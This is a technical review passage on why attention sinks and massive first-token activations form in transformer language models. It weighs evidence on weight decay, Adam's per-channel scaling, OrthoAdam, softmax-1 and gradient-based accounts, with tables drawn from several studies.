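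Gu and colleagues include an L2 penalty in their loss formula, but they report using AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1. In their weight decay experiment, the result at 0.1 also exactly matches their default AdamW run. They almost certainly varied AdamW's weight decay rather than an L2 penalty, and the calculations below assume this.

### Sinks at eight strengths of decay

A weight that receives no gradient shrinks to 37% of its size in $1/(\eta\gamma)$ steps, which is the timescale of decay. The table shows the results of Gu and colleagues and two columns that they don't report, calculated from their settings. The first is the timescale at the peak learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴. The second is the fraction of a weight that would remain after the 20,000-step run without any gradient, assuming that the cosine schedule ends near zero.

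| Decay γ | Timescale (steps) | Weight left after the run | Sink ratio | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100% | 15.20% | 3.72 |
| 0.001 | 2,500,000 | 99.6% | 15.39% | 3.72 |
| 0.01 | 250,000 | 96% | 15.23% | 3.72 |
| 0.1 (default) | 25,000 | 67% | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 14% | 41.08% | 3.80 |
| 1.0 | 2,500 | 2% | 37.71% | 3.90 |
| 2.0 | 1,250 | 0.03% | 6.13% | 4.23 |
| 5.0 | 500 | practically none | 0.01% | 5.24 |

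Attention sinks form without weight decay, so decay can't be their cause. Settings up to 0.01 make no measurable difference, as their sink ratios lie within 0.19 percentage points of one another, much less than a single attention head would contribute. This is probably because decay acts too slowly at these settings. At 0.01, its timescale is more than twelve times the length of the run, so it removes only about 4% of a weight. The default of 0.1 raises the sink ratio by the equivalent of two or three heads. The ratio rises much more at 0.5, where the timescale is a quarter of the run.

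More sinks don't mean a better model here. The run with a weight decay of 1.0 had a loss of 3.90 and a sink ratio of 37.71%. In the learning-rate experiment, the run with the lowest peak rate and the default number of steps had a loss of 3.92 but a sink ratio of only 2.90%.

Training breaks down at a weight decay of 2.0 and above. A loss of 5.24 corresponds to a perplexity of 189, compared with 41 without decay. With a timescale of 500 steps, the weights quickly lose anything that recent gradients don't reinforce. Very small query and key weights would also make all attention scores nearly equal. Evenly spread attention doesn't count as a sink in a 64-token text, so the sink ratio would fall to zero. This plausibly explains the last two rows, but we would need the sizes of the weights to confirm it.

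The effect of a decay of 0.1 also depends on how long the run is relative to the timescale. In the 7B model of Sun and colleagues, which has a lower peak learning rate, the timescale is about 33,000 steps. If the run processed 100B tokens, it lasted 50,000 steps, which is longer than the timescale, while the small model's run was shorter than its own. The same decay should therefore have a larger effect in the 7B model, as the experiments show.

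### Fewer sinks but larger activations without decay

Sun and colleagues compared only two weight decay values, 0.1 and zero. Turning weight decay off lowered the sink ratio from 46.0% to 33.8%, raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275, and worsened perplexity from 10.1 to 10.4.

The larger activation doesn't produce more sinks, because attention heads receive only the normalized vector. Once one entry dominates a vector, tripling that entry hardly changes the output of RMSNorm, so the keys hardly change either.

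In another experiment that supports this, Sun and colleagues added a second RMSNorm at the output of each block, which limits how much a block can add to the residual stream. The largest activation fell to 520, but the sink ratio was 44.7%, close to the standard model's 46.0%, so a model can evidently have a normal number of sinks without an activation in the thousands. Perplexity improved slightly, to 9.8.

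Weight decay limits massive activations by shrinking the weights that produce them. The feed-forward block multiplies two projections of its input together, and a third matrix maps the product back to the residual stream. In the channels with massive activations, Sun and colleagues found unusually large entries in the third matrix and nearly parallel rows in the two projection matrices. The size of the activation therefore depends on three weights multiplied together, and decay shrinks all three. If each were about 48% larger, that alone would raise the activation from 3,818 to 12,275.

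The loss does little to stop this growth. Suppose someone multiplied the embedding table and the last weight matrix of every block by the same positive number $c$. Every vector in the residual stream would become $c$ times as large. Since $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(ch) = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)$, every block and the output layer would still receive the same input, and the model would make the same predictions. The loss is therefore indifferent to the overall scale of these weights. If $w$ is the vector of all of them, its gradient $g$ is at right angles to $w$, and a step of plain gradient descent makes $w$ longer:

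$$\lVert w - \eta g\rVert^2 = \lVert w\rVert^2 + \eta^2\lVert g\rVert^2$$

AdamW rescales each gradient entry separately, so its steps aren't exactly at right angles to the weights. But nothing in the loss pulls the weights' overall scale back down, whereas weight decay does so at every step.

Sun and colleagues report only the largest value, 12,275, so it is unclear whether the massive activation grew relative to the rest of its vector or the whole residual stream grew.

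The paper's token budget is inconsistent, but the size of the effect also makes a run of 50,000 steps more likely than the 5,000 listed in the appendix. With a decay of 0.1, a weight without gradients would shrink to about 44% of its size over 50,000 steps, but only to 92% over 5,000. Over the shorter run, the product of three such weights would fall by about a fifth, which is too little to account directly for a threefold difference.

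### Why decay might increase sinks

RMSNorm's behaviour explains why sinks don't increase along with the massive activation, but not why they become rarer without weight decay. Sun and colleagues treat the sink ratio as a sign of healthy optimization, because disabling decay and using an extreme learning rate both lower it. Their run without decay fits this view, since its perplexity is worse. The small model doesn't, because its sink ratio more than doubled between decays of 0.1 and 0.5 while the loss got worse.

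More specifically, decay may change how large each update is relative to the weights. AdamW's step depends on the learning rate and recent gradients, not on the size of the weights. The same step changes the direction of a long weight vector less than that of a short one, so if weights grow without decay, training should resemble training at a lower learning rate.

The 7B results are consistent with this. The model trained without decay has a perplexity of 10.4 and a sink ratio of 33.8%, which fall between those of the runs with peak learning rates of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ (10.7 and 31.8%) and 3 × 10⁻⁴ (10.1 and 46.0%). Its largest activation is far above those of both runs, which would make sense if the overall scale had grown. The idea could also explain why the sink ratio rises and then falls in the decay experiment, as it does in the 7B learning-rate experiment, because raising either decay or the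 learning rate makes updates larger relative to the weights.

The small model's results fit this explanation less well. Without weight decay, its sink ratio is lower, as expected, but its loss isn't worse, whereas halving the learning rate did make the loss worse. Neither study tested the explanation, but recording the sizes of the updates and weights during training would be an easy way to do so.

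### Massive activations as a response to gradients

In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) offer a rival explanation based on the backward pass, the part of training that computes gradients. They argue that sinks concentrate gradients on the first token and that massive activations develop to damp these gradients.

Attention weights carry gradients backwards as well as values forwards. If $g_t$ is the gradient at a head's output for token $t$, and $A_{t,s}$ is the attention that token $t$ gives to token $s$, the gradient at the value $v_s$ is

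$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t \ge s} A_{t,s}\, g_t$$

A sink therefore collects gradients from nearly every later token. Suppose 2,048 tokens each give half their attention to the first one. If their gradients were all equal, the total would be 1,024 times the gradient of a single token. If the gradients had unrelated directions, they would partly cancel and the total would be about 23 times as large. Chen and colleagues turn this into a bound. They assume that the gradients share an average $\mu$ and differ from it by random noise:

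$$M_s^2\lVert\mu\rVert^2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L}\rVert^2 \;\le\; M_s^2\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \sigma^2 S_s + \rho\,(M_s^2 - S_s)$$

Here $M_s$ is the total attention that token $s$ receives, and $S_s$ is the sum of the squared attention weights. $\sigma^2$ and $\rho$ bound the size of the noise and its correlation between tokens. If $\mu$ isn't zero, more attention to the sink raises the lower bound on the expected size of the squared gradient.

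RMSNorm then reduces the gradient on its way back to the residual stream. The gradient can grow by at most a factor of

$$\frac{\max_j |\text{gain}_j|}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}$$

where $x$ is the token's vector before normalization, $\mathrm{rms}(x)$ is its root-mean-square value, and the gains are the learned multipliers that follow the normalization. A massive activation makes $\mathrm{rms}(x)$ large and so lowers this limit. Peng and colleagues' argument about the first token's steady direction relies on the same division.

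Measurements agree with this explanation, both in the models with 0.1B to 1B parameters that Chen and colleagues trained and in four open models with 7B to 9B. At the normalized input to attention, the first token's gradient is typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. Most of the excess comes through the values, and a smaller part through the keys. The first token's query contributes nothing because this token can attend only to itself, so changing its query has no effect. Despite the concentration, the total gradient in the residual stream changes little across an attention block. RMSNorm reduces the gradient most where the activation is largest.

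These are correlations, so Chen and colleagues also intervened. Their method, V-scale, multiplies each value vector by a factor that depends on its length:

$$\hat v = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2 + C}\,v$$

Each head learns its own constant $C$, which starts near the typical squared length of a value at initialization. V-scale leaves long values almost unchanged. The first token's values are usually short, so V-scale shrinks both them and their gradients. For example, if $\lVert v\rVert^2$ is a ninth of $C$, V-scale multiplies both $v$ and the gradients at right angles to it by 0.1.

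In the 0.3B model, V-scale reduced the median gradient ratio for the first token from about 40.3 to 5.6. The sinks remained, but the first token's activations became much smaller, especially at the output of the feed-forward blocks. The 1B model with V-scale showed the same pattern and had a perplexity of 22.83 on Wikipedia text, compared with 22.84 for the standard model.

V-scale also changes the values in the forward pass, which could be why massive activations shrink. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained another 0.3B model that used the original values in the forward pass and applied V-scale's rule only to gradients. Massive activations shrank by a similar amount, and many sinks remained. This result is the strongest evidence for the gradient account because the model's forward pass is standard.

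The control still allows another interpretation. With the changed gradient rule, training no longer follows the true gradient of the loss. The early layers may learn to build the massive activation through the value path. Weakening that path would then prevent the activation even if the activation never served to damp gradients.

The theory also doesn't explain why training would produce large activations. The bound shows that a large activation is enough to damp a gradient, but gradient descent reduces the loss, not the size of gradients. The right-angle argument may offer an explanation. The first token's vector varies little between texts, so it behaves somewhat like a set of weights. Large gradients at right angles to it would lengthen it, and the added length would weaken later gradients. This is conjecture, and Chen and colleagues don't make this argument.

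### Telling the explanations apart

If weight decay restrains massive activations by keeping the weights small, training without it should make the activations larger, whether or not sinks become more common. The result from Sun and colleagues fits this prediction.

The effect of weight decay is harder to derive from the gradient account. Turning decay off removed over a quarter of the sinks, which should reduce the gradient on the first token and the need for a large activation, but the activation tripled. This is still consistent with the account if the weights grew, because larger value weights also send larger gradients back to the attention input. Chen and colleagues can't settle the question with their runs, since every run uses a weight decay of 0.1.

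Training a V-scale model without decay would be a good test. Massive activations should stay small if they mainly respond to gradients, but grow again if decay is the main restraint. Measuring the first token's gradient in standard models with and without decay would also help. Both explanations may be partly right, with gradients driving the growth and decay limiting it.

### Earlier work on outliers and quantization

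Work on quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits, had already connected training settings with large activations. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) concluded that outlier dimensions depend on training conditions and are not an inherent product of scale. Scale had been suspected because quantization seemed to cause sharp drops in performance only in models above 6 billion parameters. The conditions they examined included weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the model during training), gradient clipping (a cap on gradient size) and number format.

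That conclusion is about outlier channels, so it can't be applied directly to massive activations on one token, and even less so to attention sinks. Sun and colleagues cite the paper for the claim that outliers become more pronounced in larger models, although its main point is that model size alone doesn't determine them.

Which parameters decay can also matter. In early tests on a small model from the OPT family, *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) found that applying decay to the gains of the normalization layers strongly reduced the largest activations, with similar performance before quantization. Developers usually exempt these gains; Chen and colleagues, for example, apply decay only to weight matrices. A gain multiplies the input to an entire block, so when gains are exempt, the model can enlarge activations by increasing them without being restrained by decay. Without decay on the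 gains, the largest activation in OPT-125m averaged 340. Adding a gate to the attention heads cut this to between 33 and 47, depending on the gate's design, and the gates also helped in models whose gains did decay.

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) trained models with up to 7B parameters, a size at which earlier researchers expected systematic outliers. A redesigned transformer block kept peak kurtosis below 10 at 7B and matched the loss of the standard pre-norm design. For its quantization tests, the paper changed the training setup cumulatively, by removing dropout, raising the peak learning rate from 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, increasing AdamW's $\epsilon$ from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵, and then replacing AdamW. Weight decay wasn't one of the changes, so these tests don't measure its effect.

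## Adam's per-parameter scaling

Adam, which AdamW extends with separate weight decay, probably causes unusually large values to concentrate in single channels. Its role in making the first token's vector so long is less certain, and attention sinks can form without Adam.

Adam may cause large values to gather in a few channels because it scales the step of each weight separately. This ties its updates to the axes in which the computer stores the weights, which researchers call a privileged basis. Plain gradient descent has no preferred axes in the hidden space, so it should spread a large vector over many channels.

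### Rotating the hidden space

Suppose someone rotated the residual stream by replacing every vector $h$ with $Rh$, where $R$ is a rotation matrix. This mixes the channels but preserves lengths. To compensate, they would multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by $R$, and add the reverse rotation $R^\top$ to every matrix $W$ that reads from it. If RMSNorm has a single gain for all channels, each block still receives the same input:

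$$WR^\top\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Rh) = WR^\top R\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = W\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)$$

The rotated model makes the same predictions with different numbers in its channels. Rotation could turn a 4,096-channel vector with one entry of 3,818 into a vector with the same norm whose entries are all about 60, leaving no massive activation.

Plain gradient descent preserves this equivalence throughout training. If $Q$ rotates the weights $\theta$, it rotates their gradient too, and so the updated weights:

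$$Q\theta - \eta\,Q\nabla\mathcal{L} = Q\,(\theta - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L})$$

Momentum, an average of past gradients, rotates in the same way. So does weight decay, because it multiplies all weights by the same number. The starting weights are usually drawn from a normal distribution, which has no preferred direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all directions mix many channels, so a large vector should almost never line up with one channel by chance.

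Adam doesn't preserve the equivalence, because it squares the gradient entry by entry, and squaring the entries of $Qg$ gives a different result from rotating the squared entries of $g$.

The length of Adam's step depends on the choice of axes. At the first step, Adam's bias-corrected averages equal $g$ and $g^2$, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by $\eta$ (ignoring $\epsilon$). In two dimensions, the gradient $(1, 0)$ gives the step $(\eta, 0)$, with length $\eta$. If the axes are turned by 45°, the same gradient becomes $(0.71, 0.71)$ and the step becomes $(\eta, \eta)$, with length $\sqrt2\,\eta$. Gradient descent takes a step of length $\eta$ in both cases.

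This proves that Adam depends on the axes, but not that it favours large values along them. If anything, the step along a single axis is the shorter one. With a gradient of $(1, 0.001)$, gradient descent moves the second weight a thousandth as far as the first, whereas Adam moves both by $\eta$. In the turned axes the gradient is about $(0.71, 0.71)$ again, so Adam steps $(\eta, \eta)$ there, which moves the first stored weight by $\sqrt2\,\eta$ and the second not at all. Adam therefore amplifies a small gradient only when it belongs to one stored weight, which could let a few weights grow much more than they would under gradient descent.

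Even if this is right, a preference for certain axes only explains where a large value appears. A massive activation also requires a long vector, and rotating a vector toward an axis doesn't change its length. The experiments on Adam are easier to interpret if the location of large values and the length of the vector are considered separately.

### Normalization gains and number format

Other parts of training besides Adam could also single out channels. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tested two alternatives in a 200-million-parameter model in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023). In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 channels exceeded 6 at least once in a large batch of text. These are outlier channels, not massive activations on the first token.

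They measured alignment by kurtosis. If a model has no preferred axes, each feature points in a random direction, and the entries of its vector follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. Their model's kurtosis was far higher. When they randomly rotated the same vectors, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3, so the large values depended on the axes.

Elhage and colleagues' model used LayerNorm, which predates RMSNorm and, unlike it, subtracts the mean of the channels. Both the subtraction and the separate gain for each channel depend on the axes. They also trained a version with no subtraction and a single shared gain. It performed as well as the original, and its values were, if anything, more extreme.

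Rotating a finished model barely changed its loss, and the change was much smaller than the difference between training runs with different random seeds. This is evidence against the other possible explanation, number format. Computers lose digits when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might have benefited from keeping large and small features in separate channels.

Rounding could still matter during training, so they also trained models with fixed rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. One model, which used the same rotation for every block, performed as well as the baseline, and the kurtosis in its residual stream was close to 3. But when measured in the blocks' own axes, its vectors were about as extreme as those in the standard model. The large values had moved to the axes in which the weights are stored, which are also the axes along which Adam scales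 its updates.

Another model had a different rotation for every read and write. It performed equally well and showed only slight signs of alignment within its blocks. A single layer's bias toward certain channels therefore seems weak, and strong outlier channels form only when many layers share the same axes.

Elhage and colleagues provisionally blamed Adam, but only because they had ruled out the other explanations they knew of. They didn't train a model with a different optimizer.

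### Training without Adam

Caples and Neuhaus made that comparison in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained a 12-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD (stochastic gradient descent, which is plain gradient descent on random batches of data) plus momentum. They report that excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed around 0 with SGD.

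SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Because the losses matched, poor training of the SGD model can't alone explain the difference. This is strong evidence that Adam causes outlier channels in a model of this size. We can infer little from it about the first token, since the example that Caples and Neuhaus plot is the last token of a sentence.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, compared more optimizers in a GPT-2-style model with 130 million parameters. All the runs in the table below use one shared normalization gain and a modified softmax, called softmax-1:

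$$A_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(z_{t,i})}{1+\sum_{j \le t}\exp(z_{t,j})}$$

Here $z_{t,i}$ is the attention score. The extra 1 lets a head's weights add up to less than 1, which removes the need for a sink. In these runs, the first token received the most attention in only about 2% of all pairs of head and query token.

| Optimizer | Steps | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
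| Adam | 40,000 | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432.0 |
| RMSProp | 40,000 | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302.2 |
| SGD with momentum | 320,000 | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| SGD without momentum | 320,000 | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |
| OrthoAdam | 40,000 | 26.8 | 3.0 | 43.5 |

RMSProp, which is Adam without the average of past gradients, still divides by the size of each weight's gradient and still produces outliers. SGD with momentum nearly removes them and reaches a better perplexity than Adam, although it had eight times as many steps. OrthoAdam, Kaul and colleagues' own optimizer, runs Adam in rotated coordinates. It keeps Adam's scaling and changes only the axes, so its low kurtosis is the most specific support for the rotation argument.

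The softmax change had already removed most sinks from all five models, so this comparison can't show whether the optimizer affects sinks or what would happen to a first-token massive activation that accompanies a sink.

### A toy task with sinks

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, trained very small transformers on an artificial task called Bigram-Backcopy. When they replaced Adam with SGD and kept the standard softmax, attention sinks remained, but the first token's vector no longer became unusually long.

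Each sequence in the task consists of a start token followed by characters from a vocabulary of 64. The next character normally depends only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. But after a "t", an "e" or a space, the next character copies the one before that "t", "e" or space, so "at" is followed by "a".

A model with one attention head and one feed-forward block can learn this. The feed-forward block learns the ordinary character probabilities, and the head copies. After a "t", "e" or space, the head attends to the preceding character. Everywhere else, copying would make the prediction worse, so the head attends to the start token, whose value vector is very short. Guo and colleagues call the head dormant in these cases.

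During training, the growth of attention to the start token and the shortening of its value vector reinforce each other. A short value makes attention to the token harmless, so training increases that attention. Any remaining value would then disturb the predictions more, so training shortens it further.

For the mathematics, they fixed everything the model had already learned and let only the start token's attention score and value change. Let $\alpha$ be the score, with all other scores set to zero, and let $M$ be the number of other tokens. The start token then receives a share of

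$$\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+M}$$

When $\alpha$ is large, the unwanted contribution of the other tokens is proportional to $e^{-\alpha}$. The prediction error shrinks at this rate, and so does the effect of changing $\alpha$. The gradient is roughly the product of the two, which gives

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = c\,e^{-2\alpha} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha(t) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\log t + \text{constant}$$

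The sink keeps strengthening, but more and more slowly. Training ten times as long multiplies $e^\alpha$ by about 3.2, which would raise the sink's attention share from 50% to 76%.

The value vector approaches a vector with the same number in every entry. In this simplified model, the head's output goes straight into the prediction scores, and adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predictions. If the value vector starts random, its length falls by a factor of about $\sqrt{64} = 8$.

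These results don't prove that a strong sink has to form. Each one holds one of the two quantities fixed, and when both can change, the theory also allows stable states with a small $\alpha$. The theory describes plain gradient descent with infinitely small steps, but Guo and colleagues compare it with an experiment that used Adam.

In that experiment, the model had nearly solved the task after 1,000 steps, but the sink kept strengthening. The start token's score rose roughly logarithmically between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, then faster, and levelled off at around 100,000 steps. The published curve is rescaled to between 0 and 1, so readers can use it to check the shape but not the factor of ½.

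Models with one or two layers developed attention sinks, but the first token's vector became unusually long only in models with at least three layers. Its length grew linearly with the number of training steps when the optimizer was Adam. Models trained with SGD still had sinks but not the long vector. Replacing softmax with ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to add up to 1, removed both the sinks and the long vector.

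In the deeper models trained with Adam, deleting the output of the first layer shortened the vector and removed the sink in the next layer. This matches the experiment on LLaMA3-8B. The sinks that formed under SGD resemble those in the model with DynamicTanh.

The rotation argument alone can't explain Guo and colleagues' SGD result, because they measured the vector's length. Adam seems to affect length as well as alignment, at least in this toy task. The vector might also have grown under SGD with much longer training.

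### What larger models add

Guo and colleagues examined checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an openly released model, up to step 449,000, but didn't repeat the change of optimizer in a large language model. Attention in layer 24 concentrated quickly on the first token and the full stop, which together received 90% to 100% of it. The values of these tokens shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000, and the first token's vector lengthened linearly throughout training.

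The similarity to the toy task is encouraging, but it comes from one layer and one short prompt. Guo and colleagues list the logarithmic growth of the score as inconclusive in large models. The linear growth in length also differs from the pattern in the Pythia checkpoints, where the ratio of the largest activation to the median rose more and more slowly in the middle layers. The measures are different, but a ratio would probably also have risen steadily in OLMo, because the length of its other vectors settled at a small value.

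Dormant heads exist in large models. One head in LLaMA 2 7B attends mostly to the first token in Wikipedia text but not in computer code. Deleting its output greatly increases the loss on code but hardly affects the loss on Wikipedia. Whether a head has a sink can therefore depend on the text, and an average over mixed text may hide this.

### OrthoAdam and softmax-1

OrthoAdam gives a more direct test of whether Adam's axes cause massive activations. It draws a random rotation $Q$ for each parameter tensor at the start and keeps it fixed. At every step it rotates the gradient, computes Adam's usual averages, and rotates the resulting step back:

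$$\bar g_s = Q g_s, \qquad \bar m_s = \beta_1 \bar m_{s-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,\bar g_s, \qquad \bar v_s = \beta_2 \bar v_{s-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,\bar g_s^2$$

$$\theta_s = \theta_{s-1} - \lambda_s\eta\, Q^\top\!\left(\frac{\bar m_s/(1-\beta_1^s)}{\sqrt{\bar v_s/(1-\beta_2^s)}+\epsilon}\right)$$

Here $\lambda_s$ is the learning-rate schedule. With a gradient of $(1, 0.001)$ and a rotation of 45°, OrthoAdam's first step wouldn't move the second weight, but Adam would move it as far as the first.

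Kaul and colleagues trained 60M, 130M, 350M and 1.4B-parameter GPT-2-style models and a 130M-parameter LLaMA-style model, all on C4, a large collection of web text. They trained the models on between 21B and 126B tokens, in sequences of 256 tokens. For the three smallest models, they tried OrthoAdam and softmax-1 separately and together. The table shows the two 130M models. The last column is the share of cases in which a head attends most to the first token, which isn't the same as the sink ratio. The other measures are averages over layers.

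| Model and softmax | Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Largest activation, first token | Largest activation, other tokens | First token most attended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, standard | Adam | 22.9 | 514.9 | 141.5 | 7,018 | 1,015 | 52.7% |
| GPT-2, softmax-1 | Adam | 22.7 | 175.4 | 144.2 | 1,134 | 968 | 2.4% |
| GPT-2, standard | OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 446.4 | 20.2 | 4,285 | 433 | 42.4% |
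| GPT-2, softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | 22.8 | 10.1 | 7.3 | 318 | 262 | 1.9% |
| LLaMA, standard | Adam | 17.4 | 435.0 | 170.0 | 4,623 | 1,627 | 10.5% |
| LLaMA, softmax-1 | Adam | 17.2 | 208.2 | 181.2 | 1,340 | 1,229 | 1.6% |
| LLaMA, standard | OrthoAdam | 17.4 | 435.8 | 169.5 | 4,686 | 1,629 | 10.3% |
| LLaMA, softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | 17.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 161 | 157 | 1.7% |

In the GPT-2-style model, OrthoAdam mostly removes outlier channels, and softmax-1 mostly removes the differences between the first token and the others. OrthoAdam alone cuts the kurtosis of the other tokens by 86%, but that of the first token by only 13%. The first token's largest activation falls by 39% but is still 4,285. Softmax-1 alone lowers the first token's largest activation nearly to the level of the other tokens but leaves their kurtosis unchanged. The 60M model shows the same pattern.

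This is evidence against the simple claim that Adam's choice of axes causes massive activations. Kaul and colleagues conclude that sinks and outlier activations are unrelated problems with separate solutions. Their conclusion fits the outlier channels but not the first token, whose largest activation fell sixfold when softmax-1 removed the sinks.

The results for the LLaMA-style model are harder to interpret. With the standard softmax, OrthoAdam had no visible effect on any kind of outlier, but with softmax-1 it removed nearly all of them. A strong sink may create outliers in some other way, which would hide the optimizer's contribution. All activation measures for the two standard-softmax runs also agree to within 2%, which is surprisingly close for runs with different optimizers. Repeating these runs would help rule out a mistake.

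It is also unclear why the first token's large value is still concentrated in a few channels when the optimizer doesn't favor any channels. The rotations may cover less than the formula suggests. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a full $Q$ would have a trillion entries, yet the combined changes add less than 1 GB of memory in the three smaller GPT-2-style models. So OrthoAdam must rotate smaller pieces, perhaps only one dimension of each matrix, and some scaling along the residual stream's channels could remain.

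The normalization gains also affect outliers. In Kaul and colleagues' shorter runs of 40,000 steps, OrthoAdam with softmax-1 gave a kurtosis of 3.0 when the model had one shared gain, but 380.9 with a separate gain for each channel. Adam gave 230.4 with the same separate gains. Elhage and colleagues ruled out the gains as the source of the outliers, but they removed the gains while keeping Adam, which shows only that outliers don't need separate gains. Kaul and colleagues' result suggests that separate gains can be enough to produce outliers when the optimizer works in rotated axes. LLaMA models normally have separate gains, so changing only the optimizer may not prevent outliers in them.

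The largest models had either both changes or neither. At 350M parameters, the two changes together reduced the first token's largest activation from 40,196 to 388 and its kurtosis from 820 to 3.1. With a kurtosis near 3 and about a thousand channels, typical entries must be around 100, so even the largest value of 388 doesn't stand out. At 1.4B parameters, the largest activation fell from 56,798 to 182 and perplexity hardly changed (13.4 and 13.3).

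When Kaul and colleagues rounded the weights of the 1.4B models to 4 bits, perplexity rose from 13.4 to 3,578 in the standard model but only from 13.3 to 13.6 in the modified one. With a coarse 8-bit format for weights and activations, it rose to 45.1 in the standard model and 13.5 in the modified one. The advantage at 4 bits was smaller in the LLaMA-style model, where perplexity was 19.7 with the changes and 21.5 without them. All these tests compare models with both changes to models with neither, so they can't show how much of the benefit comes from OrthoAdam.

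### Why Adam might lengthen the vector

Kaul and colleagues suggest that outliers begin with weights whose average squared gradient is unusually small. Under Adam, such weights take disproportionately large steps, especially early in training. In their 130M model, the channels with unusually large output weights in the feed-forward blocks do have unusually small average squared gradients.

Causation could also run the other way, because RMSNorm shrinks the gradient of a dominant channel. Suppose a token's vector has 4,096 channels, with one entry of size $a = 3{,}818$ and all others of size 1. Raising the large entry by 1 changes the normalized vector about 3,600 times less than raising an entry by 1 would if all entries had size 1. For large $a$, this sensitivity falls as $1/a^2$, so a channel that has become dominant receives very little gradient from that token.

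The same calculation shows how Adam could keep the activation growing. Suppose training pushes $a$ upwards with a force proportional to $1/a^2$:

$$\text{gradient descent: } \frac{da}{dt} = \frac{c}{a^2} \;\Rightarrow\; a \propto t^{1/3} \qquad\qquad \text{Adam: } \frac{da}{dt} = c' \;\Rightarrow\; a \propto t$$

Under gradient descent, doubling $a$ takes eight times as much training. Adam compensates for the shrinking gradient, so $a$ grows linearly and doubling it takes only twice as much. The calculation assumes that the gradient keeps its sign and that the relevant weights get most of their gradient from the first token. The second assumption is plausible because the feed-forward block that creates a massive activation responds strongly to very few tokens.

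This would explain both the linear growth that Guo and colleagues observed with Adam and the lack of growth with SGD. It fits the OrthoAdam result less well. Rotation mixes the dominant channel's tiny gradient with larger ones, so Adam should no longer scale it up, yet the first token's activation in the GPT-2-style model only fell from 7,018 to 4,285. Recording the squared-gradient averages early in training would show whether they become small before or after the activation grows.

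Muon and SOAP, which transform the gradient of a whole weight matrix, provide a separate test of Adam's role.

### Adam's own settings

Changing Adam's settings affects both attention sinks and massive activations. In their 7B model, Sun and colleagues varied $\beta_2$, which controls how long past squared gradients affect Adam's updates.

| β2 | Approximate memory (steps) | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
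|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10.1 | 49.0% | 2,832 |
| 0.95 (default) | 20 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10.7 | 20.9% | 1,855 |

The longest memory more than halves both the sink ratio and the largest activation, but it makes the model worse. Increasing the setting from 0.9 to 0.95 leaves perplexity unchanged and slightly lowers the sink ratio, but raises the largest activation by about a third. The exact shape of either trend is uncertain because there are only three settings, with one run for each.

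A high $\beta_2$ may act like a lower learning rate. If a weight's gradients suddenly become ten times smaller, the old squared gradients are 100 times too large, and Adam's steps are too small until the old average decays. That average takes about 90 steps to fall by a factor of 100 at $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and about 4,600 steps at 0.999. In the same 7B model, halving the peak learning rate worsened perplexity as much as a high $\beta_2$ did but reduced the sink ratio and the largest activation less, so slower training may not be the whole explanation.

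Adam scales each weight separately at every value of $\beta_2$, so this experiment, which changes only the length of the average, doesn't test the rotation argument. Kaul and colleagues' algorithm uses a default of 0.999. If their standard Adam runs used it too, then 0.999 doesn't prevent massive activations in general, because those runs had first-token activations in the thousands.

$\beta_1$ controls how much Adam averages past gradients. RMSProp, which corresponds to $\beta_1 = 0$, produced half the kurtosis of Adam (70.5 against 140.0), so this averaging seems to strengthen outlier channels but is not necessary for them. Adding momentum to SGD had a similar but much smaller effect, raising kurtosis from 3.2 to 5.0. All four models used softmax-1, so a first-token activation that depends on a sink might respond differently to gradient averaging.

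Adam adds $\epsilon$ to the typical gradient size before dividing by it, so a large enough $\epsilon$ should weaken the effects of Adam's scaling. In Kaul and colleagues' 130M model, the average squared gradients of one channel's feed-forward output weights sum to between about $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-6}$. Each channel has roughly 3,000 such weights, so a typical gradient is between $2\times10^{-6}$ and $2\times10^{-5}$. The usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$ is too small to matter at that size. An $\epsilon$ of $10^{-5}$ would cut steps to about a sixth of their size for the weights with the smallest gradients and about two thirds for those with the largest. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* used this value, but only alongside other changes.

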